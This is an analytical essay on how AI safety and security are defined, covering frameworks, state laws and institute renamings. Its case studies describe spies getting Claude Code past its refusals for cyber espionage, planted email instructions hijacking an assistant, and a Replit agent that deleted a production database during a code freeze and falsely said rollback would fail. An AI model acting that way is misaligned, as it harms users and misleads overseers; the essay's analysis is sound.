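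Companies may also be tempted to draw the boundary too tightly. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to the International AI Safety Report, argues that engineers can design safety into whole systems but not into AI models alone. For example, a medical chatbot that gives the right dose in milligrams may still be dangerous on a ward where the nurses' screens show micrograms. A developer that drew the boundary around the model would miss this danger.

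*The Conscience Fallacy* draws different boundaries for safety and security. Safety covers the whole system, including the people in it and their foreseeable misuse of it, while security applies at the line a policy draws, often around a single component. The paper concludes that much of what laws and company frameworks call AI safety is really security, because it keeps a model within limits its developer chose without showing that the remaining risk to everyone else is acceptable. The paper is right that a model can obey every limit and still hurt people, but its relabeling goes further than the directional split requires. If a developer blocks a model's access to a dangerous tool to protect the public, the block is a safety measure, and stopping an attacker from removing it is security.

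### Accidents that damage the system

The UK government, like Qi and colleagues, limits security to malicious attacks, so the power fault that scrambles a car's memory again belongs to neither field. This definition also weakens one of the split's main attractions, which is that people can classify a problem without knowing anyone's motives. They can still identify safety problems that way, but before calling corrupted training data a security problem, they must ask whether somebody corrupted it on purpose.

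Other directional definitions rely less on malice. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* defines security partly as protection from "unauthorized use", which depends on permission, not motive. Bloomfield and Rushby's definition, as Zhao reports it, doesn't mention attackers, so the scrambled memory falls under security.

The simplest repair is to adopt that version and accept that a flood in a data center is a security problem, which sounds odd but keeps the principle intact. The alternative is to keep malice in the definition of security and treat accidental damage as a matter of reliability, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines separately as consistently performing an intended function under the conditions a system was designed for. That is closer to how people talk, but it uses motive again to separate security from reliability. Either repair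 works for most purposes, since the owner usually bears the cost of a broken machine that hurts nobody. The boundary problem is worse because it can change how we classify cases where people do get hurt.

### Has "safety" come to mean too much?

A definition of safety that covers every harm AI does to the world may be too broad. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" in AI has undergone concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of words about harm. One of his examples is "bullying", which in the 1970s meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word later expanded to include milder behavior, such as a single unintended slight (vertical creep), and new settings, such as offices and the internet (horizontal creep).

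Fearnley and Habli measure how far the meaning of "safety" has widened against a baseline from safety science, the study of accidents and how to prevent them. In that field, a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Harm here means damage to human health, property or the environment, and damage to health is mostly physical injury or severe psychological damage such as trauma. The acceptable level of risk depends on the industry and the system's purpose.

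They find horizontal creep in the addition of systemic injustices, such as biased hiring software, and existential risks, such as a superintelligent system that escapes human control. They also find vertical creep, because researchers and regulators now consider milder effects on mood and emotional well-being, such as the anxiety that a manipulative chatbot can cause.

One of their examples is the UK document with the clear directional definition, which lists effects on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the "safety-relevant properties" that the institute would evaluate. Its definition of safety covers social and economic harms and sets no minimum severity. After the UK's AI summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the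 trend to asking America's workplace safety regulator to prevent discrimination and find jobs for laid-off workers.

Fearnley and Habli don't list malicious use as another case of creep. They mention it only in lists quoted from others, such as a discussion paper for the 2023 summit that divided AI risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Their baseline limits the kind and severity of harm but sets no condition on intent. Pedestrians whom a driver deliberately runs over suffer physical injury, the most traditional safety harm. A supporter of the intent-based split could still argue that safety engineers used to study accidents and that adding deliberate harm stretched the word "safety", but Fearnley and Habli's evidence about kinds of harm doesn't establish that.

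The best reply to the charge of creep is that direction was never meant to settle which harms are serious enough to count. People can combine it with a limit, for instance by defining safety as preventing unacceptable risks to health, property and the environment from an AI system. The intent-based split needs a limit just as much, since under Lin and colleagues' definition, biased software refusing a loan by mistake would be a safety problem.

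Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the creep in the meaning of "safety" is good or bad overall. A broader meaning can push developers to look for harms they would otherwise miss and to state which ones they claim to have dealt with, but it has also set researchers against one another. A vague meaning lets companies engage in "safetywashing", presenting general improvements in their models as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli ask people to be explicit about what they mean by the word. For example, a hospital buying a chatbot could start by deciding whether a chatbot that merely upsets patients counts as unsafe.

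## Using both questions, or neither

Some people avoid choosing between intent and direction. They either ask both questions about every risk or ask neither and start from the losses they want to prevent.

### Six categories instead of two

The best-known attempt to use both questions comes from people who protect power stations and telephone networks. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) reviewed existing definitions of safety and security and found two main distinctions behind them: system versus environment, which is the directional split, and malicious versus accidental harm, which is the intent-based split. SEMA stands for system, environment, malicious and accidental.

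SEMA also adds a third direction to the directional split. Harm can go from the environment to the system, go from the system to the environment, or begin and end within the system. Combining these three directions with two kinds of cause gives six categories.

The extra direction covers some cases that the directional split can't. For example, if the developer's servers are part of the system, the coding agent that deletes its own training records from them causes accidental harm within the system.

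Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet use SEMA to show what people already mean by "safety" and "security". They placed the definitions from three sectors (the power grid, nuclear power, and telecommunications and data networks) in the framework and found "inconsistencies and overlaps". Large infrastructure involves many organizations and engineering disciplines, and a misunderstanding early in the design can waste time or leave a risk that each team thinks the other is handling.

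Nuclear experts and grid engineers use the word "security" differently. *A comparative approach to nuclear safety and nuclear security* (2009), a report from the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, says that safety and security deal with "similar risks but different causes", so nuclear experts separate them by intent. Grid engineers have long called a network "secure" if it can suddenly lose a line or a generator without a blackout, whether a saboteur or a storm caused the loss. When a tree falls on the line that supplies a nuclear plant, the grid operator may therefore call it a security problem while the plant's staff call it a safety problem.

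The table below repeats the exercise for AI, with an example for each of SEMA's six categories. It applies three definitions from earlier sections, taking each one literally. The definition from Bloomfield and Rushby is the purely directional one that Zhao reports.

| Category | Example | Lin and colleagues | UK government | Bloomfield and Rushby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious, environment to system** | A thief copies a chatbot's model | Security | Security | Security |
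| **Malicious, system to environment** | A fraudster gets a chatbot to write an email in the style of a bank | Neither | Safety | Safety |
| **Malicious, within the system** | One of the chatbot's administrators sabotages its hidden instructions | Security | Security | Neither |
| **Accidental, environment to system** | Lightning destroys the only copy of a model | Neither | Neither | Security |
| **Accidental, system to environment** | A chatbot that learned from bad data recommends a dangerous dose | Safety | Safety | Safety |
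| **Accidental, within the system** | A coding agent deletes its own training records by mistake | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The administrator belongs in the third row only if the analyst counts staff as part of the system. Lin and colleagues would object to classifying the fraudster as "neither", since they want deliberate misuse to count as a security problem.

The three definitions give the same label in only two rows, the thief and the dangerous dose. None covers the coding agent, and a committee comparing the definitions in prose could easily miss that.

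SEMA's main advantage is that nobody has to give up their preferred term. A regulator who wants to cover thieves and saboteurs but not fraudsters can name the categories without using the word "security". The resulting sentences are clumsy, but two agencies could read them and agree on which agency has to act.

### The judgments that remain

SEMA still requires analysts to judge intent. If nobody knows whether a mistake or an attack is making a hospital's software recommend too much warfarin, an analyst can work out the direction of the harm but must then guess between two categories.

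SEMA also depends on the system boundary, so RobotCorp and Google would still disagree about the direction of harm from a flaw in Google's model. SEMA's third direction, harm within the system, creates one more way to disagree. The flaw would fall under it if RobotCorp counted the model as part of its own system.

Using both questions makes chains of events easier to classify. For the hijacked car, an analyst can record malicious harm to the system and then malicious harm to the environment, without having to find one name for the whole incident.

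SEMA is less helpful with the car that learned to clip cyclists because its training score rewarded quick trips. Nobody was malicious, so SEMA classifies the case as accidental harm from the system to the environment, along with the case of the pedestrian whom the software missed in heavy rain. That classification may be right, but the absence of malice is the only reason SEMA gives for it.

### Starting from the loss

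Young and Leveson (2013), engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue in *Systems thinking for safety and security* that it is a mistake to begin with causes at all. They propose that security analysts shift their focus from threats to the broader structure that let the system become vulnerable. An attacker exploits that vulnerability but didn't necessarily create it.

Leveson (2020) argues in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* that people can define words however they like, so a definition should be judged by whether it helps them solve the problem. Leveson prefers one inclusive definition that combines safety and security. In this approach, an accident is any undesired or unplanned event that leads to a loss, whether or not anyone intended it. The people with a stake in the system decide what counts as a loss. Losses might include deaths, pollution, a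 failed mission or a ruined reputation.

There is also a practical argument for starting with losses. A hospital can write a one-page list of the outcomes it can't accept, but a list of its possible attackers would never be complete, and it knows very little about most of them. It also has much more control over its own design than over its attackers. A nuclear operator doesn't need intelligence about terrorists to know that it must not release radiation.

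The approach treats safety and security as problems of control. Each part of an organization or machine limits what the part below it can do and receives feedback about what is happening there. A controller needs an accurate picture of the thing it controls. For example, an air-defense crew may shoot down a friendly aircraft they mistake for an enemy, whether a broken radio misled them or an enemy tricked them.

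Young and Leveson's method is called STPA-Sec, an extension of a technique for analyzing accidents called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Zhao lists it among several methods that researchers have developed to analyze safety and security together. A hospital that wanted to use software to recommend warfarin doses could apply it like this:

1. **Choose the losses.** The hospital decides that it can't accept a patient dying or suffering serious injury from a wrong dose.
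2. **Identify the hazards.** A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Here, the hazard is that a patient's dose is too high for the way her blood is clotting. She may be fine for a while, but a fall could then kill her.
3. **Draw the controls.** The software recommends a dose, a doctor approves it and a nurse gives it. A blood test then shows how quickly the patient's blood clots, and the result goes back to the software and the doctor.
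4. **List the unsafe actions.** The software might raise the dose when the patient's blood already clots too slowly, or fail to recommend stopping the drug when she starts to bleed. It might recommend a new dose before the latest test result arrives, or keep her on a high starting dose for too long.
5. **Work out how each could happen.** The software might raise the dose because it has the wrong idea of how her blood is clotting. Perhaps the laboratory changed its units, or a result went into another patient's file, or somebody altered the result on purpose.

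Attackers come up only in the last step. The earlier steps are the same for accidents and attacks, so one team can do them once. The hospital might then require a recent test result that matches the patient's wristband before the software can recommend a dose, and a pharmacist's approval for any increase of more than 20%. These rules would catch many mistakes and some sabotage without anyone having to know which had occurred.

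The method can also reveal problems in which nothing is broken. The doctor may assume the software has checked the latest blood test, while the software's designers assumed the doctor would. An engineer looking for faulty components and a security team looking for an intruder would both find nothing.

The evidence for STPA is stronger for accidents than for attacks. In comparisons with older techniques, it found the same ways for a loss to happen and many more, apparently with less effort. When its developers began promoting the security version, they had some encouraging case studies. But at the start of 2014, a formal comparison with red teams (people who attack a system to test it) was still unfinished.

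### Laws that list events

Lawmakers have found their own way around the dispute. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the state about any "critical safety incident". It applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Instead of defining safety or security, the law lists four kinds of event, which appear in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025):

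| Event | What it involves | Does it require injury or damage? |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone accesses, changes or copies the model's weights without authorization** | Theft or tampering | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| **A catastrophic risk comes true** | Help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or loss of control | Yes, on a catastrophic scale |
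| **Developers or users lose control of a model** | Loss of control | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| **A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring** | Deception by a model | No, but it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The deception item excludes tests in which evaluators were trying to get the model to deceive them.

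California's legislators mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" in their opening findings, but they don't require a developer to sort an incident into one or the other before reporting it. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally, but it doesn't have to give a motive.

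New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same four events. The final version, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report once they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred; California allows 15 days. Both states require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Investigators may well not know within three days whether somebody tampered with a model, so a reporting rule that depended on intent would be hard to follow.

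The two laws are not independent evidence that listing events works. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, the amendments the governor signed in March 2026 brought New York's law closer to California's. New York's law does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

Still, a list has an advantage over a pair of labels because overlaps between its items do little harm. Suppose a thief alters a model's weights, the developer loses control of the model and somebody dies. The incident fits two of the four items, but the choice between them doesn't matter because the developer has to file the same report either way. It would matter if the two items led to different duties.

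### What the lists leave out

Gaps in a list matter more than overlaps. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident in either state. This is odd, because a stolen model is the standard example of an AI security failure, and the state might want to know about it before the thief uses it. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the bill, shows that an amendment added the requirement of death or bodily injury. California's list now mostly follows the direction of harm after all, since a theft counts only if the harm reaches people outside.

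An earlier New York State Senate draft of the RAISE Act was much broader than the final law, and is a better example of ignoring the cause. A single item covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights. A thief, a careless employee and a model that copied itself off the company's servers would all have triggered the same duty to report. The incident didn't have to hurt anyone, but it had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

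The final lists can also leave out smaller accidents. If a powerful chatbot gave one patient a fatal dose because of bad training data, nobody would have touched the weights or been deceived, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. The developer would have to report it only if the mistake counted as "loss of control", a term neither law defines. The same problem arises if a prankster uses a hidden instruction to trick the chatbot into giving the dose. Both laws deal with the most serious dangers from advanced AI, so this omission may be deliberate, but it means the lists can't replace a general account of AI safety.

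The final laws avoid the question of what a human attacker meant, but their wording may still require someone to decide what a model was trying to do. One kind of catastrophic risk involves a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Those crimes usually depend on a person's state of mind, so a court might have to imagine what state of mind a human would have had. The earlier New York draft was more explicit, referring to crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". Both final laws also cover a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" its developer's controls, which sounds like a purpose. *California's SB 53*, a summary by the policy organization Future of Privacy Forum, describes this item as a model "deliberately evading developer safeguards".

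### Who should build the defense

The larger weakness of starting from losses is that a list of losses doesn't tell an organization which defenses will work or whom to hire. For example, the hospital requires a pharmacist to approve any dose increase above 20%. If the laboratory confuses milligrams with micrograms, a number can be wrong by a factor of 1,000, and the pharmacist will see it at once. But an attacker who knows about the limit can raise the dose by 15% a week, which roughly doubles it in five weeks without any increase reaching the pharmacist. If the attacker can also alter the blood tests, the patient's doctor may not notice either.

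This is the checksum problem again. Young and Leveson's method allows for attacks, because its last step includes intentional causes, but somebody must still think like an attacker. A hospital that used the method to justify doing without security experts would probably find the laboratory's mistake but miss the 15%.

Starting from losses can also obscure useful information about accidents. The method assumes bad conditions around the system whether or not an adversary arranged them, and it produces scenarios instead of probabilities. This approach suits attacks better than accidents. After a car company's engineers list every way the software could miss a stop sign, they still need to know how often each one happens to decide what to fix first.

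Lawmakers also bring the distinction back when they turn from reporting to prevention. A company can report a theft and a malfunction on the same form, but it needs different teams to prevent them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must describe, among other things, how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer, and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. The law puts the protection of weights under its own heading, "cybersecurity practices".

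The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines the approaches in a similar way. One chapter covers both safety and security for the most advanced models, but developers make separate commitments within it about safety measures and security measures. The joint chapter makes it harder to forget either subject, and the separate commitments make it clear that a company needs to do both kinds of work.

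Johnson's doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Assuring Safety and Security* (2020), offers a way to organize that work. Safety and security engineers remain in separate disciplines but exchange particular information at agreed points. In a partial evaluation, the approach was somewhat useful for showing how risks in one field affect the other. One case study is an insulin pump. Safety engineers on such a project might tell the security engineers which malfunctions could give a patient an overdose, and the security engineers could then check whether an attacker could cause any of them.

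## Deliberate misuse of a working system

When a fraudster asks a chatbot for an email in the style of a bank and gets one, the misuse is a security problem if classified by intent and a safety problem if classified by direction of harm. Many real cases are harder to classify because the person must first get past the developer's guardrails.

### The Claude Code espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI tool for writing and running software, and concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had tried to break into about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a handful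 of cases.

Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses in networks, breaking in and sorting the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The spies chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

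Claude also frequently overstated what it had found, and sometimes it reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The spies had to check its results, which slowed them down. Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Afterward it improved the software that flags suspicious use.

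Claude's coding skills worked as intended, but the spies got around the refusals of harmful requests that Anthropic had trained into it. The case therefore combines misuse with a defeated safeguard, and its label under the directional split depends on who is classifying it.

Anthropic would naturally draw the system boundary around Claude and its guardrails. It then had a security problem, in terms of the direction of harm, when outsiders defeated the guardrails, and a safety problem when its system broke into other people's computers. A targeted chemical company would draw the boundary around its own network. Claude is outside that boundary, so the break-in is a security problem by direction as well as by intent. Members of the public would be more concerned that an AI system had helped spies get into government agencies that hold their records, which is a safety problem by direction.

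Judged by intent, all of them had a security problem, because the spies acted deliberately. This single answer is convenient for the authorities coordinating a response, but it doesn't show that each party can do different things. The chemical company could repair its network without ever learning that Claude was involved, whereas only Anthropic could close the accounts.

### Asking, persuading and planting

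People use the word "misuse" for situations that differ in who the attacker is and what safeguards, if any, he has to defeat. The fraudster with the polite email never runs into a guardrail, while the spies had to get past one. Sometimes the user does nothing wrong, as when a stranger emails her hidden instructions and her AI assistant follows them, forwarding her private messages to him.

| What happens | By intent | By direction |
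|---|---|---|
| **A fraudster asks for a polite email and gets it** | Security | Safety |
| **A user talks a model past its guardrails** | Security if the user means harm, otherwise unclear | Security for the guardrail, safety for any harm that follows |
| **A stranger plants instructions in an email that the model reads** | Security | Security, plus safety if the user is harmed |

Planting instructions is a security problem under both splits, because the stranger who does it means harm and attacks the system from outside. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to language models receiving their instructions and the material they are working on through the same channel. A model may therefore obey a sentence it was only supposed to summarize, a flaw similar to one databases have had for decades.

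Vassilev and colleagues call an attack "direct" if it comes from the system's main user and "indirect" if it comes from a third party, often with the user as the victim. To defend against indirect attacks, a developer can train an assistant to trust its user's instructions over anything in a document, or let it handle untrusted material only in narrowly defined ways. Neither measure helps much if the user is the attacker.

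People disagree more about a user who deliberately gets around a model's guardrails. Suppose a pharmacist is checking a prescription and asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller would be fatal. The chatbot refuses, and she rewords the question until it answers. She meant no harm, but a poisoner might have typed the same words. Separating safety from security by intent requires knowing which of them was typing. If the split is by direction of harm, the guardrail failed in both cases, although refusing the pharmacist was probably a mistake.

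Lin and colleagues treat bypassing a chatbot's filters as a security problem, but they also list "avoiding generation of inherently harmful instructions" as a safety goal for chatbots and count content filters and training on human feedback among safety tools. A company that followed their scheme would have its safety team build the guardrail and its security team defend it. The directional split divides the work the same way, so the dispute over guardrails mostly concerns people like the pharmacist and what to call the harm after a guardrail fails.

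### NIST's definition of misuse

In a taxonomy written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal. Three of the goals are familiar from ordinary computer security: breaching a system's availability, integrity or privacy. For AI that generates text or images, they add a fourth, "misuse enablement", in which an attacker deliberately gets around technical restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use.

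Under this definition the spies carried out an attack, but the fraudster with the polite email did not. A ban on fraud in the chatbot's terms of service doesn't count, because the restriction has to be technical, such as refusal training or the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The pharmacist arguably did carry out an attack, since the definition requires deliberately getting around a restriction but not a wish to hurt anybody.

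NIST's label therefore depends on what the owner chose to restrict. Suppose two companies offer the same chatbot, but only one has added a filter against impersonating banks. A fraudster who gets past the filter to write a fake bank email has attacked that company's system. If he gets the same email from the other chatbot just by asking, it doesn't count as an attack, so the company without the filter would have fewer attacks to report.

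Defining misuse this way is useful because the techniques for getting around guardrails are often similar whatever the attacker wants, so engineers can study them without first agreeing on which uses of AI are harmful. NIST's taxonomy covers only attacks, so Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. The fraudster's polite email doesn't fit the taxonomy either, because the chatbot wrote exactly what he asked for. A government that relied on the taxonomy alone would need another way to deal with fraud like his.

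### Two institutes change their names

Staff of the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute helped write NIST's taxonomy, which came out in March 2025. The UK institute had adopted the word "Security" in its name only a month earlier, and the US institute dropped "Safety" from its name that June.

The UK government announced the institute's new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release of February 14, 2025. The institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. These were safety problems under the government's 2023 definitions. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". If he was right, the government had only relabelled misuse from safety to security, a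 shift from the directional split toward the intent-based one.

Some of the work did change. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defense ministry's science organization to assess risks from advanced AI. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) said in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, that his department was dealing with bias through other programs.

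Kyle also told Parliament that risks might come not only from malicious people but from "the models themselves", and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. Neither way of splitting safety from security explains this choice of subjects. A biased hiring program and a model that escapes human control can both harm the public without anyone meaning it, so they fall in the same category whether sorted by intent or by direction of harm. The government kept escape and dropped bias because it considered escape a more serious danger, or at least one closer to national security.

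Critics mostly worried about what the institute would stop doing. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Rishi Sunak, prime minister when the institute was founded, had promised it would explore all the risks, including bias and misinformation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, feared a range of harms would now go unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought neglecting such problems could turn the public against AI.

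Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the risks of using AI in defense, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could get systems approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry. The press release announcing the British institute's new name also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic.

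The new name also conflicts with how specialists use the word "security". Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that experts agreed AI security meant protecting models from outside threats such as hacking and data theft, but disagreed about how much "safety" covered. Under that definition, an institute that studies how criminals use chatbots against the public is mostly not doing AI security.

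The American change went further. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". The center would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden malicious behavior in AI systems from adversary countries and resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. The statement mentioned neither bias nor loss of human control. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, called the change a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

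In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the British institute highly effective. By late 2026 it had found dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release, and evaluators in other countries were using its testing software. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and the institute went 17 days without access.

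Despite its new name, the institute still addresses dangers that require no attacker. In November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, told the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were very uncertain about this. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", as The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

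Burnham gave the institute the added job of publishing details of new international standards, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This is part of Britain's effort to agree on an "AI safety" compact with the other G20 countries. The government has also budgeted another £500 million for a package that includes testing advanced AI, cyber defenses and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham's four principles for the compact cover both AI that stops doing what people want and AI in the hands of "bad actors". None of them mentions bias, so the critics' fears on that point look justified.

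### The person to stop and the people to protect

British ministers could call the same work "safety" in 2023 and "security" in 2025 because misuse always involves both a person to stop and people to protect. The disagreement is about which of these should determine whether misuse counts as a safety problem or a security problem.

One argument for classifying these cases by the person's intent is that nothing else may distinguish misuse from ordinary use. An engineer hired to test a company's defenses may ask Claude for the same things as a spy. Anthropic gives a similar reason for continuing to release such models, because the skills that help attackers also help defenders, and its own investigators used Claude to analyze evidence from the espionage campaign. Making Claude worse at finding weaknesses would hamper defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic needed to find and close the attackers'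 accounts, which takes people who know how adversaries behave.

Separating safety from security by who needs protection makes more sense if nobody can stop the attacker. Anthropic could ban the spies because it controlled the computers running Claude. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and try to remove its guardrails, and the developer has no account to close. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Spies who lose access to a closed model may therefore not have to wait long for an open-weight substitute.

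Other defenses don't depend on catching anyone. Vassilev and colleagues suggest removing dangerous material from a model's training data, though this may make the model worse at other tasks, including recognizing harmful content. They also suggest that defenders use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The need is growing. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. A developer has good reason to focus on a spy while it can close his account, but once he has a capable model on his own computer, defenders are mostly left with protecting the people he might attack.

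## Model defects and accidental damage

When a chatbot trained on poor data recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, that is a safety problem under both splits. The two splits give different results when an accident damages someone's computers or data, because security teams protect those too.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a network for software executives, spent 12 days building an application with Replit's coding agent, which wrote and ran code from his plain-language descriptions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody should change the software. According to SFist (2025), the agent's directives also included one to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted his live production database anyway. Ground News' *Replit CEO Apologizes, Rolls Out New Safeguards After AI Deletes Production Database* (2025)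 reports that the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies and had generated fake data.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a database, wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what was possible. "The rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, still describes the loss as permanent in its AI-written summary.

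Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began separating development databases, where an agent can experiment, from production databases. It also improved its rollback system and added a mode that lets the agent plan but not touch live code. Tom's Hardware reports that the command to freeze code would also work in future.

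The intent split makes this a safety problem, at least if an AI agent can't mean to do harm. The directional split also makes it a safety problem for Replit, whose product damaged a customer's database. But Lemkin would naturally count the database as part of his own system and the agent as something he had let in from outside, so he had a security problem under the version of the directional split that ignores malice. This is the boundary problem again, but his side of it is unusually strong because his data lost both availability and integrity. It was unavailable until he restored it, and the agent had changed it without his permission.

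Lin and colleagues define security as protecting those properties only against intentional attacks, which excludes the loss of Lemkin's database. This definition seems too narrow for database administrators, who rely on the same backups whether data is lost to an attack or for another reason.

Replit's main fix was also a security measure. The agent had an instruction to leave the live data alone, but it could still delete it. Removing the agent's access to the database protects the data from both a confused agent and one that a stranger has hijacked with planted instructions. Replit could make that change without knowing why the agent had ignored Lemkin.

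Separating the databases is only a partial repair, though, because some agents have to work on live data to be useful. It also doesn't stop an agent from ignoring instructions or misinforming its user about what can be recovered. If Lemkin had believed the agent about the rollback, he might have lost the data for good. Ignoring instructions and misinforming users are defects in the model's behavior, and fixing them requires training.

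### A security company's accident

A much larger accident a year earlier involved no AI, but it shows how people use the word "security" when computers are damaged without an attack. On the night of July 18, 2024, CrowdStrike, a company that sells protection against malicious software, sent its customers a routine update that contained a defect. Windows computers that installed it crashed, tried to restart, and crashed again. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services for large organizations.

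"Today was not a security or cyber incident," CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said in a statement quoted by Quartz. "Our customers remain fully protected."

Kurtz was using the intent-based split, and customers needed the information it gave them. They could concentrate on repairing their machines without also checking for intruders or theft. A company that sells security also has a commercial reason to prefer this use of the word "security".

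The statement leaves out availability. A hospital loses the use of its computers whether an engineer or a criminal wrote the file that keeps them from starting. If an attacker had put the same file in the update, the machines would have crashed the same way, and people would have called it a security incident. The defenses also overlap, since sending an update to a few thousand machines first limits the damage from both mistakes and sabotage.

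The accident is also hard to separate from the attacks that followed. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that criminals were soon exploiting the incident in opportunistic attacks on organizations. Within days, customers needed their security teams on alert, even though the outage had been described as "not a security incident."

If safety and security are divided strictly by intent, the outage was a safety incident, but few people would call it that because "safety" suggests injury. In ordinary software, an accident like this is called an outage, and neither a safety team nor a security team is clearly responsible for it. Companies that run AI agents on their customers' data now have the same problem.

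### When a defect becomes a vulnerability

A defect can also change from a safety problem to a security problem while the model stays the same. Programmers usually rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a language model writes a program, it sometimes includes a package that doesn't exist. If nobody has registered that name, the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes.

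But anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. An attacker can ask a model for a lot of code, collect the package names it invents, and upload malicious software under one of them. A programmer who later gets the same name from the model and installs the package runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attacker doesn't have to contact the programmer or tamper with the model.

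If the split is by intent, the problem changes from safety to security when the attacker uploads the package. If the split is by direction of harm, it remains a safety problem for the model's developer, because the developer's product still leads to harm for people outside. But for the programmer it becomes a security problem, because her own computer is now under attack.

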